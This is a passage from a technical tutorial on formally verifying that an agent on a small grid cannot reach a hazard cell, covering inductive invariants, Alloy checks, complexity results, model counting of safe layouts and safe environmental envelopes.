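"The agent is not in (3,3)" is also true in every reachable state of this layout, but it is not inductive. An agent in (2,3) would satisfy this condition and could enter (3,3) in one move. Although the agent can never reach (2,3), the second requirement covers every state that satisfies the condition, including unreachable ones. To be inductive, the condition must also exclude (2,3).

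One way to strengthen it is to work backwards from the hazard. An agent in (2,3) or (3,2) could enter (3,3) in one move, so the invariant must exclude both cells. It must also exclude the walls at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), because the step relation would let an agent inside one of them step out into (2,3) or (3,2). The search ends there, because no agent can move into a wall. The remaining three cells are the invariant. Searching forwards from the start gives the smallest invariant, and searching backwards from the hazard gives the largest. In this layout the two are the same, so there is only one invariant.

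An invariant can also refer to the configuration, which lets it cover many layouts at once. If both cells next to the hazard have walls, "the agent is neither inside a wall nor in (3,3)" is inductive, because the agent never moves into a wall and could enter the hazard only from one of the two walled cells. This invariant proves all 32 such layouts safe, but it is often larger than the reachable set. For example, if (1,2) and (2,1) also have walls, the agent can never leave its corner, but the invariant still allows it to be in (2,2).

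Alloy can check a proposed invariant. In a copy of the grid file from which the author has deleted the `Start` fact, these lines test the three requirements for the layout with walls at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1):

```alloy
pred start  { Agent.pos = C11 }
pred layout { Wall = C13 + C22 + C31 }
pred inv    { Agent.pos in C11 + C12 + C21 }

check { layout and start implies inv } for 1 steps
check { layout and inv implies after inv } for 2 steps
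check { layout and inv implies not unsafe } for 1 steps
```

If the fact stayed in the file, the second check would consider only steps from (1,1) and wrongly accept "the agent is not in (3,3)" as inductive.

Finding the invariant is usually the difficult part. On the grid it is a short list of cells, but for a fleet of robots it might have to relate every robot's position to its battery charge and to which robot is allowed to enter a corridor. Some tools search for invariants automatically, but they may run out of time or memory before they find one.

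### Traces of any length in Alloy 6

Alloy 6 can remove the limit on steps:

```alloy
check Safe for 1.. steps
```

Complete checking in Alloy requires the user to install NuSMV or nuXmv and select it as the solver. The Alloy Analyzer translates the formal model into SMV, and the chosen tool checks traces of every length. The scope still limits the number of objects, so the state space is finite and the analysis would finish given enough time and memory, but in practice it may run out of either. The Alloy website therefore recommends complete checking only for small formal models, and only after bounded checks have stopped finding counterexamples.

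This design comes from Electrum, the research extension that became part of Alloy 6. In *Lightweight Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Systems with Rich Configurations*, Macedo, Brunel and colleagues built two checkers for it. Their bounded checker represents time as an ordered set of objects in ordinary Alloy, then tries longer and longer traces and stops at the first counterexample. Their unbounded checker translates everything into temporal logic for nuXmv. It declares the fixed parts of the model as "frozen" variables, which may start with any value but never change, so a single run covers many configurations.

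One example is a hotel that uses disposable key cards. Each room has its own sequence of keys, and its lock accepts either the current key or the next one. When a guest uses the next key, it becomes the current key and the old one stops working. The safety property is that nobody can enter a room registered to someone else. The checker found a violation in which a guest checks in, checks out without ever opening the door, and returns after the next guest has registered. The first guest's card still works because no newer card has been used in the lock. The violation requires a room with at least three keys, so testing a hotel with two keys per room would have missed it. In the corrected version, a guest who checks in must enter the room before anything else happens.

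The table shows the times for four safety checks on traces of up to 20 states. The hotel and spanning-tree examples have size four (for the hotel, up to four keys, rooms and guests), and the ring has size three.

| System | Safety property | Result | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, original | Only registered guests enter | Violated | 0.2 s | 47.5 s |
| Hotel, corrected | Only registered guests enter | Holds | 31.2 s | 3,844.2 s |
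| Spanning tree | The network's tree has no cycles | Holds | 36.4 s | 125.8 s |
| Ring | At most one leader wins | Holds | 31.9 s | 35.2 s |

The bounded checker was over 200 times faster at finding the hotel's flaw. It was also over 100 times faster on the corrected hotel, but it only examined traces of up to 20 states, whereas the unbounded checker proved the property. The two checkers took nearly the same time on the ring. The times come from an old laptop and early prototypes, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times.

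Symmetry explains part of the hotel's gap. A hotel of size four has 18,960 valid configurations, but only 520 if those that differ only in the names of rooms, keys and guests are counted as one. The bounded checker has Alloy's ability to skip such duplicates, which the unbounded prototype lacked. TLC, the standard checker for TLA+, lists every possible initial state before it starts. It took 545.2 seconds to find the flaw and 256.6 seconds to check the corrected hotel, and it ran out of memory on hotels larger than size four.

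*The Electrum Analyzer* describes a later version of the tool, which encodes bounded checks directly for SAT solvers and can split a problem into parts that several processor cores solve at once. Alloy 6 offers this splitting as an option. It works best when a counterexample exists, since any core may find it early. When there is none, splitting may make the check slower.

### Any number of agents

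Even a complete check in Alloy covers only as many agents as the scope allows. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020) remove this limit too in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*. The user describes each kind of agent with a template and leaves the number of agents open. Each variable becomes an array with one entry per agent and no maximum length. The method then checks safety with an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to formulas about things like numbers and arrays.

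The method searches backwards, like the search for an invariant on the grid. It starts with a formula for the unsafe states, such as "some robot has reached the target", and repeatedly computes a formula for the states one step earlier. If one of these formulas is compatible with the start condition, the system is unsafe. If a round adds no new states before that happens, the system is safe. A formula that mentions "some robot" applies to a swarm of any size, so the search doesn't need to fix the number of robots.

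In the paper's main example, robots must pass through waypoint A or B to attack a position that a cannon defends. The cannon can block one waypoint with a pulse and fire at robots in the other, but each shot is certain to hit only one of them. Suppose the cannon always blocks A and fires at B whenever robots arrive there. This stops a single attacker, but if two robots move to B together, one may get past. A check with one robot would therefore give the wrong answer.

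The verification result also depends on how the formal model treats simultaneous actions. Felli and colleagues distinguish interleaved systems, in which some agents that could act may stay idle, from concurrent ones, in which every agent that can act must act. In the concurrent version, a shot destroys every robot at the waypoint, and the same defence is safe against any number of attackers.

For interleaved systems, the method is proven to give only correct answers and to find a violation whenever one exists. On a safe system it may run forever, but it is guaranteed to stop if the formulas never directly compare the variables of two different agents. "Two robots are both in cell (2,2)" meets this condition because it compares each robot's position with a fixed cell, but "two robots are in the same cell" does not. On a finite grid, the second formula can be rewritten to list each cell the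 robots could share. For concurrent systems, a verdict of safe is still reliable, but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

With no restrictions on how the cannon behaves, the tool found an attack in 2.7 seconds. The cannon blocks B while the robots walk to A, then turns the pulse on A just as they leave for the target. The tool also proved in 6.7 seconds that any number of trains can share a tunnel without two being inside at once. However, adding more kinds of agent takes much more computation. With four copies of the template for ordinary trains, the proof took 58 seconds, and a version of the cannon example with four robot templates needed four million calls to the solver.

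### Finding collisions from the shape of the state space

Burns and Tang look for possible collisions between agents without searching for a trace. They treat the states of a grid as points in a geometric space and draw a line between any two states that differ by one move. If two agents can move independently, there are four possible states, depending on which of them has moved. These states are the corners of a square, which Burns and Tang fill in. They also fill in the square that a single agent makes when it walks around an empty two-by-two block of cells. For larger combinations of independent moves, they fill in cubes and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

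A missing cube in the space marks a possible collision between agents. For example, if one agent is in (1,1) of an empty 3 by 3 room and another is in (2,3), the first can move right or down, and the second can move left to (2,2). Any two of these three moves can be combined to give a filled square, but all three cannot, because moving right and then down would put the first agent in (2,2) with the second. The space therefore has three faces of a cube meeting at a corner but no cube inside them. Gromov's Link Condition, a classical test for curvature in spaces built from cubes, fails at exactly these hollow corners.

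Burns and Tang prove that, in rooms that contain only agents, the condition can fail only if two agents are a knight's move apart, as here, or two diagonal steps apart. A program can therefore look for these patterns without building the space. They also conclude that an agent needs to look only four moves ahead to detect a possible collision.

This saves a great deal of computation, but the test only identifies states in which simultaneous moves might collide. It doesn't establish whether the agents can reach those states or whether they will make those moves. It also doesn't apply to a fixed hazard like the one in the running example, which has only one agent. Burns and Tang have not extended the theorem to rooms with movable objects, and they caution against using it in real settings without further tests.

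### Continuous motion

A real car's position and speed vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and a tool has to work with whole regions of them. *Verse*, published in October 2026, does this for several agents that move along a map and observe each other through sensors. Its users write the agents' decision rules in Python.

In the highway example, each car is cruising, switching left or switching right. The map has four kinds of track, one for each lane and one for each direction of lane change. Each car therefore has up to 12 combinations of behaviour and track, and seven cars have up to $12^7$ joint combinations, about 36 million. The tool avoids listing them all by building a tree of possible executions and expanding only the combinations that arise. One operation computes the region the cars can occupy after a short time, and another creates a branch wherever a car may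 change its behaviour. The tool checks the safety conditions at every point in the tree. If a sensor is noisy, the tool considers every reading the noise could produce, so a car changes lane in some branch if any of those readings would trigger the change.

*Verse* verified a scenario with seven agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds on an ordinary laptop. On scenarios with several agents, it was about ten times faster than JuliaReach, another tool for continuous systems, but the regions it computed were looser, meaning they included more positions that no agent can reach. If one of those positions is unsafe, the tool raises a false alarm.

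### How much computing time does the question need?

The running time of these methods depends on how the system is described and whether the number of steps is limited. If someone has already listed all the states and the steps between them, checking whether an unsafe state is reachable takes time proportional to the length of the list. A formal model is usually much shorter than that list. For a finite system described by formulas, with no limit on the number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. With a horizon, or limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes SAT, which is NP-complete and so among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

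Neither classification proves that the problem takes exponential time. P versus NP is still open, so there might be a fast algorithm for SAT that nobody has found. Until recently, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 (see the first section).

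Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, explains the consequences. If no clause exceeds some fixed length, the number of steps that OpenAI's algorithm needs for $n$ variables is at most

$$2^{c \, n \, (\log\log n) / \sqrt{\log n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant, multiplied by a much smaller factor that depends on the formula's size. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a bolder conjecture about longer clauses, falls as well. Any claim that a verification problem needs a certain amount of time "assuming ETH" has therefore lost its support. The claim may still be true, but it needs another proof. The PSPACE and NP results above never depended on the hypothesis and still stand.

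The new algorithm doesn't speed up every problem that translates into SAT. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the translation creates too many extra variables. Verification can have the same difficulty. The grid's formula for four moves has 52 variables, but only seven describe the layout. Someone could try all 128 layouts and compute the reachable set for each, so an algorithm that is subexponential in the 52 variables is not necessarily an improvement.

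Practical solvers have not changed. Methods faster than exhaustive search already existed. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes one from 1985 whose running time grows like $1.618^n$, which for 100 variables means about $10^{21}$ steps instead of $10^{30}$. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm offers no gain on any formula that a computer could store. Later work has mostly simplified the proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass now have a self-contained 18-page version, developed with extensive help from ChatGPT. The speed of Alloy's solvers on a formal model still depends mainly on the model's structure.

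## How many environments are safe?

The command `check Safe` fails on the grid, but it would also fail if only one of the 128 layouts were unsafe. An architect who wants to know whether a building code helps, or which of two floor plans is safer, needs the number of unsafe layouts. Given a formula over the wall variables that is true exactly when a layout is unsafe, model counting can find this number by counting the assignments that satisfy the formula.

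### The count by hand

It helps to split the layouts according to the centre cell, (2,2). Suppose it is open. The agent has to leave its corner through (1,2) or (2,1), and both lead to the centre. It has to enter the hazard through (2,3) or (3,2), and the centre leads to both. The layout is therefore unsafe exactly when at least one cell of each pair is open. Three of the four arrangements of a pair meet this condition, and the other two corners, (1,3) and (3,1), can be anything. That makes

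$$3 \times 3 \times 2^2 = 36$$

unsafe layouts out of 64.

If (2,2) has a wall, the agent has to go around the edge. One route needs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3) to be open, and the other needs (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2). Each route leaves three cells free, so it is open in eight layouts. Both routes are open in one layout, which should count only once:

$$8 + 8 - 1 = 15.$$

In total, 51 layouts are unsafe and 77, or about 60%, are safe.

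The same method can evaluate a rule. The building code from the section on Alloy, which requires a wall in at least one of the two cells next to the hazard, permits 96 layouts. Of these, 32 are unsafe, so the code raises the share of safe layouts only from 60% to 67%.

An exact counter, which returns the true number, works in much the same way. *#∃SAT* (Aziz, Chu and colleagues, 2015) explains that many of these programs extend the search inside a SAT solver. The counter sets a variable, simplifies the formula, and counts each branch separately, as with the wall at (2,2). If what remains splits into parts that share no variables, it counts each part and multiplies the results, as with the two pairs of cells. If the formula is already true with $k$ variables unset, it adds $2^k$ to the count. It also stores the count for each part in case the same part turns up again.

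Counting solutions is usually much harder than finding one. Valiant proved in 1979 that it is #P-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are each easy to check. Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte (2026) point out in *Model Counting*, a report on a research meeting, that counting stays hard even when every clause has only two literals, although finding a solution is then easy.

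### Counting layouts, not routes

The formula for bounded model checking encodes the agent's positions as well as the walls, so each solution is a layout together with a trace. With a horizon of four moves, there are six routes to the hazard. Each route needs three open cells, and the other four can be open or walled, which allows 16 layouts per route. The formula therefore has $6 \times 16 = 96$ solutions. The layout without walls accounts for six of them, one for each route.

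Of the 128 layouts, 51 (40%) are unsafe, but dividing the 96 solutions by 128 would give 75%. A longer horizon makes the error worse. With five steps there are 624 solutions, because the agent can pause along the way or do something else after reaching the hazard, but there are still 51 unsafe layouts.

The remedy is to count only the distinct values of the wall variables. This is a projected count. If $F(w, s)$ is a formula over walls $w$ and positions $s$, its projected count onto the walls is

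$$\left|\{\, w : \exists s \; F(w,s) \,\}\right|.$$

A layout with at least one route to the hazard counts once, however many routes it has. *SymMC*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, gives a smaller example using the formula $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_3 \lor \neg x_4)$, which has nine solutions. Projected onto $x_1$ and $x_2$, these solutions give 3 distinct assignments, because the two variables cannot both be false. Projected onto $x_1$ and $x_4$, they give 4, because every combination of those two variables extends to a solution.

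A counter can find a projected count by choosing values for the walls first, then looking for just one route to the hazard in each layout. But even deciding whether one layout belongs in the count may require solving a SAT problem, so projected counting can be harder in theory than ordinary counting. Aziz and colleagues used projected counting to measure the robustness of plans, by counting the initial states from which a given plan still reaches its goal.

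### Why it is easier to count the unsafe layouts

A layout is unsafe if some trace reaches the hazard, and safe only if every trace avoids it. A projected count can give the number of layouts in which some trace has a property, but not the number in which every trace has it. Trying to count the safe layouts by replacing "the agent reaches (3,3)" with "the agent never enters (3,3)" and projecting onto the walls would give 128, because the agent can stay where it is in every layout. That count includes any layout in which the agent can avoid the hazard, even if it can also reach it.

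The usual solution is to count the unsafe layouts and subtract:

$$2^7 - 51 = 77.$$

Counting the safe environments requires the total number of configurations, which may have to be counted separately if constraints such as a building code rule some out. The horizon must also be long enough to reveal every unsafe configuration.

The safe layouts can be counted directly if the formula describes the whole reachable set instead of a single trace. Let $r_{c,t}$ mean that the agent could be in cell $c$ after at most $t$ moves. Only $r_{11,0}$ is true at the start, and after that

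$$r_{c,t+1} \leftrightarrow r_{c,t} \lor \Big(\neg w_c \land \bigvee_{d \in N(c)} r_{d,t}\Big).$$

The earlier rule for a single trace had a one-way arrow, which left the agent a choice. Here the arrow goes both ways, so the walls determine every other variable. Adding $\neg r_{33,4}$ therefore gives a formula with exactly 77 solutions. This encoding needs a variable for every state at every step, so for larger systems subtraction is usually the only practical choice.

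### Counting in Alloy

The standard Alloy Analyzer can show instances one after another but cannot count them. *AlloyMC* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) added a `count` command, which works like `run` but reports the number of instances.

AlloyMC predates Alloy 6 and has no `var`, so the grid has to be described without time. After deleting the agent and the facts about its moves, an author can write:

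```alloy
pred safe { C33 not in C11.*(adj :> (Cell - Wall)) }
count safe expect 77
```

The operator `:>` keeps only the pairs in `adj` whose second cell is open. The asterisk follows those pairs any number of times, so the expression after `not in` is the set of cells that the agent can reach. The `expect` clause gives the number, or a comparison such as `expect >= 70`, that the author believes is right, and AlloyMC reports whether the count matches. A fact that is too strong, like the faulty building code, would change the count, which gives the author another way to notice the mistake.

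AlloyMC always computes a projected count. When Kodkod translates a formal model, it creates primary variables, which record the contents of the declared relations, and many auxiliary variables, which keep the formula short. The auxiliary variables could inflate the count, so AlloyMC projects onto the primary ones. Projection does not always prevent AlloyMC from counting routes, however. If the model had represented time explicitly and declared the agent's positions as a relation, the positions would be primary variables too, and AlloyMC would count pairs of layouts and traces.

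The tool offers two counters, ProjMC, which is exact, and ApproxMC, which is approximate. Yang and colleagues tried both on 14 commands from ten Alloy specifications, with a limit of 60 seconds, about as long as they thought a user would wait. These are six of the results:

| Command | Exact count | Time | Approximate count | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging system, some state | 88,505,010 | 0.27 s | 88,080,384 | 1.63 s |
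| River-crossing puzzle, no object in two places | 512 | 1.39 s | 544 | 0.41 s |
| Doubly linked list, valid lists | 5,080 | 19.58 s | 4,736 | 2.75 s |
| Queens puzzle | 92 | 28.35 s | 92 | 24.72 s |
| Hotel, no bad entry | none | timed out | 18,176 | 18.40 s |
| Messaging system, out-of-order messages | none | timed out | none | timed out |

ProjMC timed out on four commands, and ApproxMC timed out on two of those. Where both finished, their counts differed by less than 8%. Running time had little to do with the size of the count. ProjMC counted the 88 million instances of the messaging formula a hundred times faster than the 92 instances of the queens puzzle, because the messaging formula has only 76 primary variables and the queens formula has over 8,000.

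### Approximate counting by random hashing

An approximate counter estimates the number of solutions to a formula much as one might estimate the size of a crowd, by counting a small random section and scaling up. It adds random constraints that divide the solutions into cells of roughly equal size, counts the solutions in one cell with a SAT solver, and multiplies by the number of cells.

Each constraint is a parity condition, also called an XOR. The counter picks a random subset of the variables and flips a coin to decide whether the number of true variables in it must be even or odd. About half of the solutions usually satisfy the constraint. After $m$ constraints, about one solution in $2^m$ remains, so the estimate is the number of remaining solutions times $2^m$. For a projected count, the constraints use only the variables of interest, such as the walls.

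On the grid, one possible constraint is that the total number of walls is even. Of the 51 unsafe layouts, 26 satisfy it and 25 don't, so the estimate is 52 or 50. But a constraint containing only the centre cell splits them into 36 and 15, which gives 72 or 30. To guard against such uneven splits, the counter repeats the procedure with new constraints and takes the median. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) shows that the variance of an estimate depends on how unevenly the chosen parities split the solutions. Shorter constraints are easier for the solver to handle but give a weaker guarantee.

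The user sets two numbers, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a permitted risk of failure $\delta$. If the true count is $N$ and the counter returns $c$, then

$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon} \le c \le (1+\varepsilon)N\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

*Model Counting in the Wild* (Shaw and Meel, 2024) used $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. With these settings, the answer for the 51 unsafe layouts would fall between 29 and 91 at least 80% of the time. In practice the errors are usually much smaller, and the user can ask for more precision. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (2026) uses $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which would put the answer between 49 and 53 at least 90% of the time. These probabilities come from the counter's random choices, not from how likely any layout is.

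The tolerance is relative to the count being estimated, which matters when the safe count is found by subtracting the unsafe count from the total. Suppose a building has $2^{20}$ configurations, about a million, and only 1,000 are safe. A 5% error in the unsafe count is about 50,000 configurations, so the subtraction gives almost no information about the number of safe ones. If only 1,000 are unsafe, the same tolerance allows an error of about 50, and the safe count is very accurate.

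Some formulas allow a simpler method. A layout of the grid is unsafe if all the cells on route 1 are open, or all those on route 2, and so on up to route 6. This formula is an "or" of several "ands", and efficient sampling algorithms for such formulas have existed for decades. One algorithm picks at random one of the 96 pairs of a layout and an open route, then checks whether the route is the lowest-numbered open route in that layout. Each unsafe layout has exactly one pair that passes, so the check succeeds with probability 51/96, and multiplying the observed success rate by 96 gives an estimate of the number of unsafe layouts, which is 51. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) gives a newer sampling algorithm that adapts its stopping point to the results so far. Listing the routes is difficult for larger buildings. A 10 by 10 grid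 has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners, and the agent may need a longer route if there are walls in the way.

### What happens when mirror images count once

The grid is symmetric about the diagonal from the start to the hazard, so a layout and its mirror image are either both safe or both unsafe. One might count each such pair once.

Sixteen layouts are their own mirror images, because the centre and each of the three mirrored pairs can be open or walled. The other 112 form 56 pairs, so there are 72 different layouts up to reflection. Of the 16 symmetric layouts, 13 are safe, and so are 32 of the 56 pairs. That makes 45 safe out of 72, or 62.5%, compared with 60.2% before. The proportion rises because a symmetric layout now counts as much as a pair, and symmetric layouts are safe more often. If each of the 128 layouts is equally likely, the chance of a safe one is still 60.2%.

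Alloy's own symmetry breaking skips duplicates that differ only in the labels of interchangeable objects. It would not merge these mirror images, because each cell has its own name. Wang and colleagues explain that when a signature contains several objects, Kodkod numbers them and adds constraints that put their table entries in order. The constraints compare each object only with the next one, so some duplicates survive. Five objects can be labeled in 120 ways, but the constraints explicitly rule out only four swaps.

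The resulting count can be hard to interpret. In *A Study of Symmetry Breaking Predicates and Model Counting*, Wang, Usman and colleagues counted binary trees with six nodes. There are 132 shapes, each with $6! = 720$ labellings, which makes 95,040 labelled trees. With Alloy's default symmetry breaking, the count was 357, which is neither the number of shapes nor the number of labelled trees. For the queens puzzle, however, the default removed every duplicate that comes from swapping queens, although it did not account for rotations of the board.

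If symmetry breaking removes different fractions of the duplicates among safe and unsafe configurations, its effect on the proportion that are safe is hard to predict. AlloyMC therefore lets users turn symmetry breaking off. This can make counting much slower. ApproxMC needed over an hour to count the solutions for seven queens without symmetry breaking, but only about a second with it. To avoid this slowdown, the SymMC tool lists the instances that remain after Alloy's symmetry breaking, then samples permutations of the labels to estimate how many instances there would be without it. It was faster than ApproxMC on about 80% of the specifications tested.

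### A proportion is not a probability

The safe share of 60% is also the probability of a safe layout if every cell is equally likely to be open or walled, independently of the others. Real buildings aren't like that. If each cell is open with probability $p$, still independently, the hand count turns into

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = p\,\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)^2 + (1-p)\,(2p^3 - p^6).$$

The first term covers layouts with an open centre, and the second covers those where the agent has to go around the edge. At $p = 0.5$, the formula gives 51/128, as it should. At $p = 0.1$, most cells have walls and the layout is safe with probability about 0.995. At $p = 0.9$, that probability falls to about 0.025. The same 77 layouts are safe in each case, but their probabilities depend on $p$.

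This is an example of weighted counting. Each value of each variable gets a weight, here $p$ for an open cell and $1-p$ for a wall. The weight of a layout is the product of the weights of its cells, and the weighted count is the sum of these products over all solutions. If every weight is 1, the weighted count is the ordinary count. Many exact counters handle weights with little extra work, because they already add the counts of branches and multiply the counts of independent parts. Marquis and colleagues describe a related technique, knowledge compilation, which turns the formula into a circuit that makes counts easy to compute. Like the formula for $P(\text{unsafe})$, the circuit may take a long time to derive but is then easy to evaluate again with new numbers.

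Engineers use weighted counting to assess power grids and communication networks. If each link fails with a known probability, the chance that two points stay connected is a weighted count, as Meel Group's *GANAK* notes. In the grid of cells, a connection makes the layout unsafe, but the calculation is the same. Some counters don't accept weights, but a user can replace each weight with extra variables. For example, a cell is open with probability 3/4 if it has two new variables and contains a wall only when both are false. An ordinary count then finds that 2,857 of the grid's $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ assignments are safe, so the layout is safe with probability about 0.17.

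The weights are only as accurate as the assumptions behind them. If one power cut unlocks every door in a building, the doors aren't independent, and multiplying their separate probabilities could make the most dangerous layout look almost impossible. If an adversary arranges the walls, averages are irrelevant because the adversary needs only one unsafe layout.

### Counting traces of systems that run over time

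Counting can also measure how often violations occur within one configuration. Torfah (2019), in *Model Counting for Reactive Systems*, studies systems that interact with their surroundings indefinitely and counts the traces that violate a requirement. For a safety property, Torfah counts the bad prefixes of a fixed length, which are finite traces that already contain a violation.

If the only wall on the grid is at (2,2), the eight open cells form a ring. At each step the agent can stay or move either way around the ring, so there are $3^4 = 81$ four-step traces, two of which reach the hazard. With five steps, 14 of the 243 traces reach it, so the share rises from 2.5% to 5.8%. These are also the probabilities that an agent reaches the hazard if it picks each option with equal probability.

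That agreement comes from this layout, where every cell offers the same number of options. On the grid without walls, six of the 157 four-step traces (3.8%) reach the hazard. An agent that chooses at random from its available options has only about a 3.1% chance of reaching it, because cells in the middle offer more options, which makes each one less likely. Torfah relates trace counts to probabilistic model checking, which computes such probabilities for systems with random behaviour.

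For liveness properties, Torfah instead counts lassos (traces that end in a loop) up to a chosen size.

Torfah also considers maximum counting, which looks for the values of some variables that maximize the number of solutions over the others. Suppose one of the seven cells has to stay open. The centre is the worst choice because it makes 36 of the remaining 64 layouts unsafe, compared with 35 for any of the four cells next to the start or the hazard, and 29 for either of the free corners. Torfah mainly uses maximum counting to limit how much secret information a system can leak through its outputs.

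### Counters in 2025 and 2026

No single counter is best for every problem. Shaw and Meel ran six counters on 2,262 problems from eleven areas of application, including the reliability of power networks and the number of valid configurations of a product, with an hour for each. ApproxMC solved 1,041 of the 1,182 projected problems, while the next best counter solved only 434. On the 1,080 problems without projection, the exact counter SharpSAT-TD solved the most, 811, while ApproxMC solved 715. At least one counter solved 2,106 of the 2,262 problems, so it is worth trying several. Recent editions of the annual model counting competition had separate tracks for plain, weighted, projected, and weighted projected counting, according to *The Model Counting Competitions 2021-2023* (2025).

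Exact counters have since improved. In *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, Soos and Meel (2025) report that Ganak2 solved 1,121 of 1,600 competition problems within an hour, compared with 1,032 for the previous best. In *The Secrets of GANAK*, Meel, Sharma and colleagues define "probabilistic exact" to mean that the counter returns the exact number with probability at least $1-\delta$. A wrong answer is unlikely, but it could be off by any amount, whereas ApproxMC limits the size of its errors. Ganak also handles projected and weighted counts, and programmers can call it from Python.

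Marquis and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that exact methods are now often faster than approximate ones, but that approximate counters still do well on projected problems. Counting unsafe configurations is usually a projected problem, because the formula must include the agent's trace but the count must exclude it. Approximation also did better in a test on formulas about fixed-width binary numbers, which could represent a robot's battery charge or speed. The counter described in *CSB* (2026) counted 640 of 661 problems in approximate mode and 418 in exact mode.

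General-purpose counters can still fail on many problems. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) used counting to measure how sensitive certain machine-learning classifiers are to changes in their inputs. Of 3,194 problems, Ganak solved 721 and ApproxMC solved 579, while a counter designed for these classifiers solved 1,552, just under half.

A wrong count is also harder to detect than a wrong counterexample. Anyone can replay a trace to confirm that it ends in the hazard, but checking a single instance can't confirm that there are 51. Marquis and colleagues report that bugs are still quite common in counters. Some exact counters therefore produce a certificate, a record of the steps behind the answer, which a much simpler program can check. *count-catcher* (2026) turns such certificates into theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Certificates are harder to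 produce for approximate counters, because they must show that the estimate lies within the promised bounds even though the exact count is unknown.

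## Which changes in the environment can a verified agent tolerate?

A safety proof covers only the environment as the engineer formally modeled it. The real environment may differ because the engineer modeled it incorrectly or because it changed later, for example when someone removed part of a wall. Proofs vary in how many such differences they can tolerate, from many to none.

### Losing one wall

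The grid has 77 safe layouts. If a builder removes a wall from one of them, the agent may gain a route to the hazard. Only 18 of the 77 stay safe whichever wall the builder removes.

Whether a layout stays safe after losing a wall depends on the six shortest routes to the hazard. A layout is safe if each of these routes has at least one wall on it, because every longer route includes all the cells of a shortest one. It tolerates the loss of any one wall if each shortest route has at least two. Walls at (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) form a diagonal that every shortest route crosses exactly once, so removing any one of them makes the layout unsafe. Walls at (1,2), (2,1), (2,3) and (3,2) block every shortest route twice, once next to the start and once next to the hazard, so the layout stays safe if any one of them is removed.

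More walls help, but their position also matters. The layout with those four walls is the only one with fewer than five that tolerates the loss of any one wall. Of the 21 layouts with five walls, only nine do. For example, the layout with (1,2) and (2,2) open and walls in the other five cells fails because removing the wall at (2,3) opens a route. All seven layouts with six walls tolerate the loss of any one wall, as does the layout with seven, for a total of $1 + 9 + 7 + 1 = 18$ layouts. Only the layout with seven walls tolerates the loss of any two.

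In the version of the grid file without time, AlloyMC can count the tolerant layouts:

```alloy
pred safeWith[w: set Cell] {
  C33 not in C11.*(adj :> (Cell - w))
}
pred tolerant {
  safeWith[Wall]
  all c: Wall | safeWith[Wall - c]
}
count tolerant expect 18
```

A builder who wants to remove several walls needs to know which ones keep the layout safe. A set of walls is minimal if it blocks every route but would no longer do so if any one of its walls were removed. There are nine such sets. Two are pairs, (1,2) with (2,1) and (2,3) with (3,2). The other seven contain the centre, one of the cells (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3), and one of the cells (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2). These choices give nine combinations, but two of them contain one of the pairs and so are not minimal. A layout is safe exactly when it contains at least one of the nine sets, so the builder may remove any walls as long as one set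 stays complete.

### Deviations and safe envelopes

Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, give a general theory of such changes. They describe the environment as a transition system

$$E = \langle Q, Act, R, q_0 \rangle,$$

where $Q$ is a finite set of states, $Act$ is a set of actions, $q_0$ is the starting state, and $R \subseteq Q \times Act \times Q$ contains the allowed transitions. If an action can lead to several states, the environment decides which one. The controller $C$ is a rule that looks at the actions so far and returns the set of actions allowed next. For an autonomous agent, this could be its policy or a permission system around it. The safety property $P$ is also a transition system, with a special error state that a trace enters when it violates the property.

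A deviation $d$ is a set of transitions added to the environment that the engineer originally assumed. The deviated environment is

$$E_d = \langle Q, Act, R \cup d, q_0 \rangle,$$

and the controller tolerates $d$ if the property still holds when it runs in $E_d$. On the grid, removing the wall at (2,2) is a deviation of four transitions, one into that cell from each of its neighbours.

The safe envelope $\Delta$ is the collection of largest tolerated deviations. Every member of $\Delta$ is tolerated, every tolerated deviation lies inside some member, and no member lies inside another. If the engineer supplies a constraint that excludes physically impossible environments, every member must also satisfy it. Meira-Góes and colleagues prove that exactly one collection meets these conditions. $\Delta$ is never empty, because the controller always tolerates the deviation that adds nothing.

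The definition excludes removed transitions because removing them can only remove traces, and removing traces cannot break a safety property. For example, blocking another cell in a safe layout cannot make the layout unsafe.

Requirements to reach a goal differ in that deleted transitions can violate them. *Non-Blocking Robustness Analysis in Discrete Event Systems* (Dony, 2025) studies systems that must always be able to reach a goal state. It looks for minimal blocking sets, the smallest groups of transitions whose deletion closes every path to the goal. If (3,3) held a battery charger instead of a hazard, the nine minimal sets of walls would correspond to these blocking sets. An engineer whose robot has to avoid a stairwell and still reach its charger must therefore consider both new openings and new obstacles.

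### The envelope of a layout

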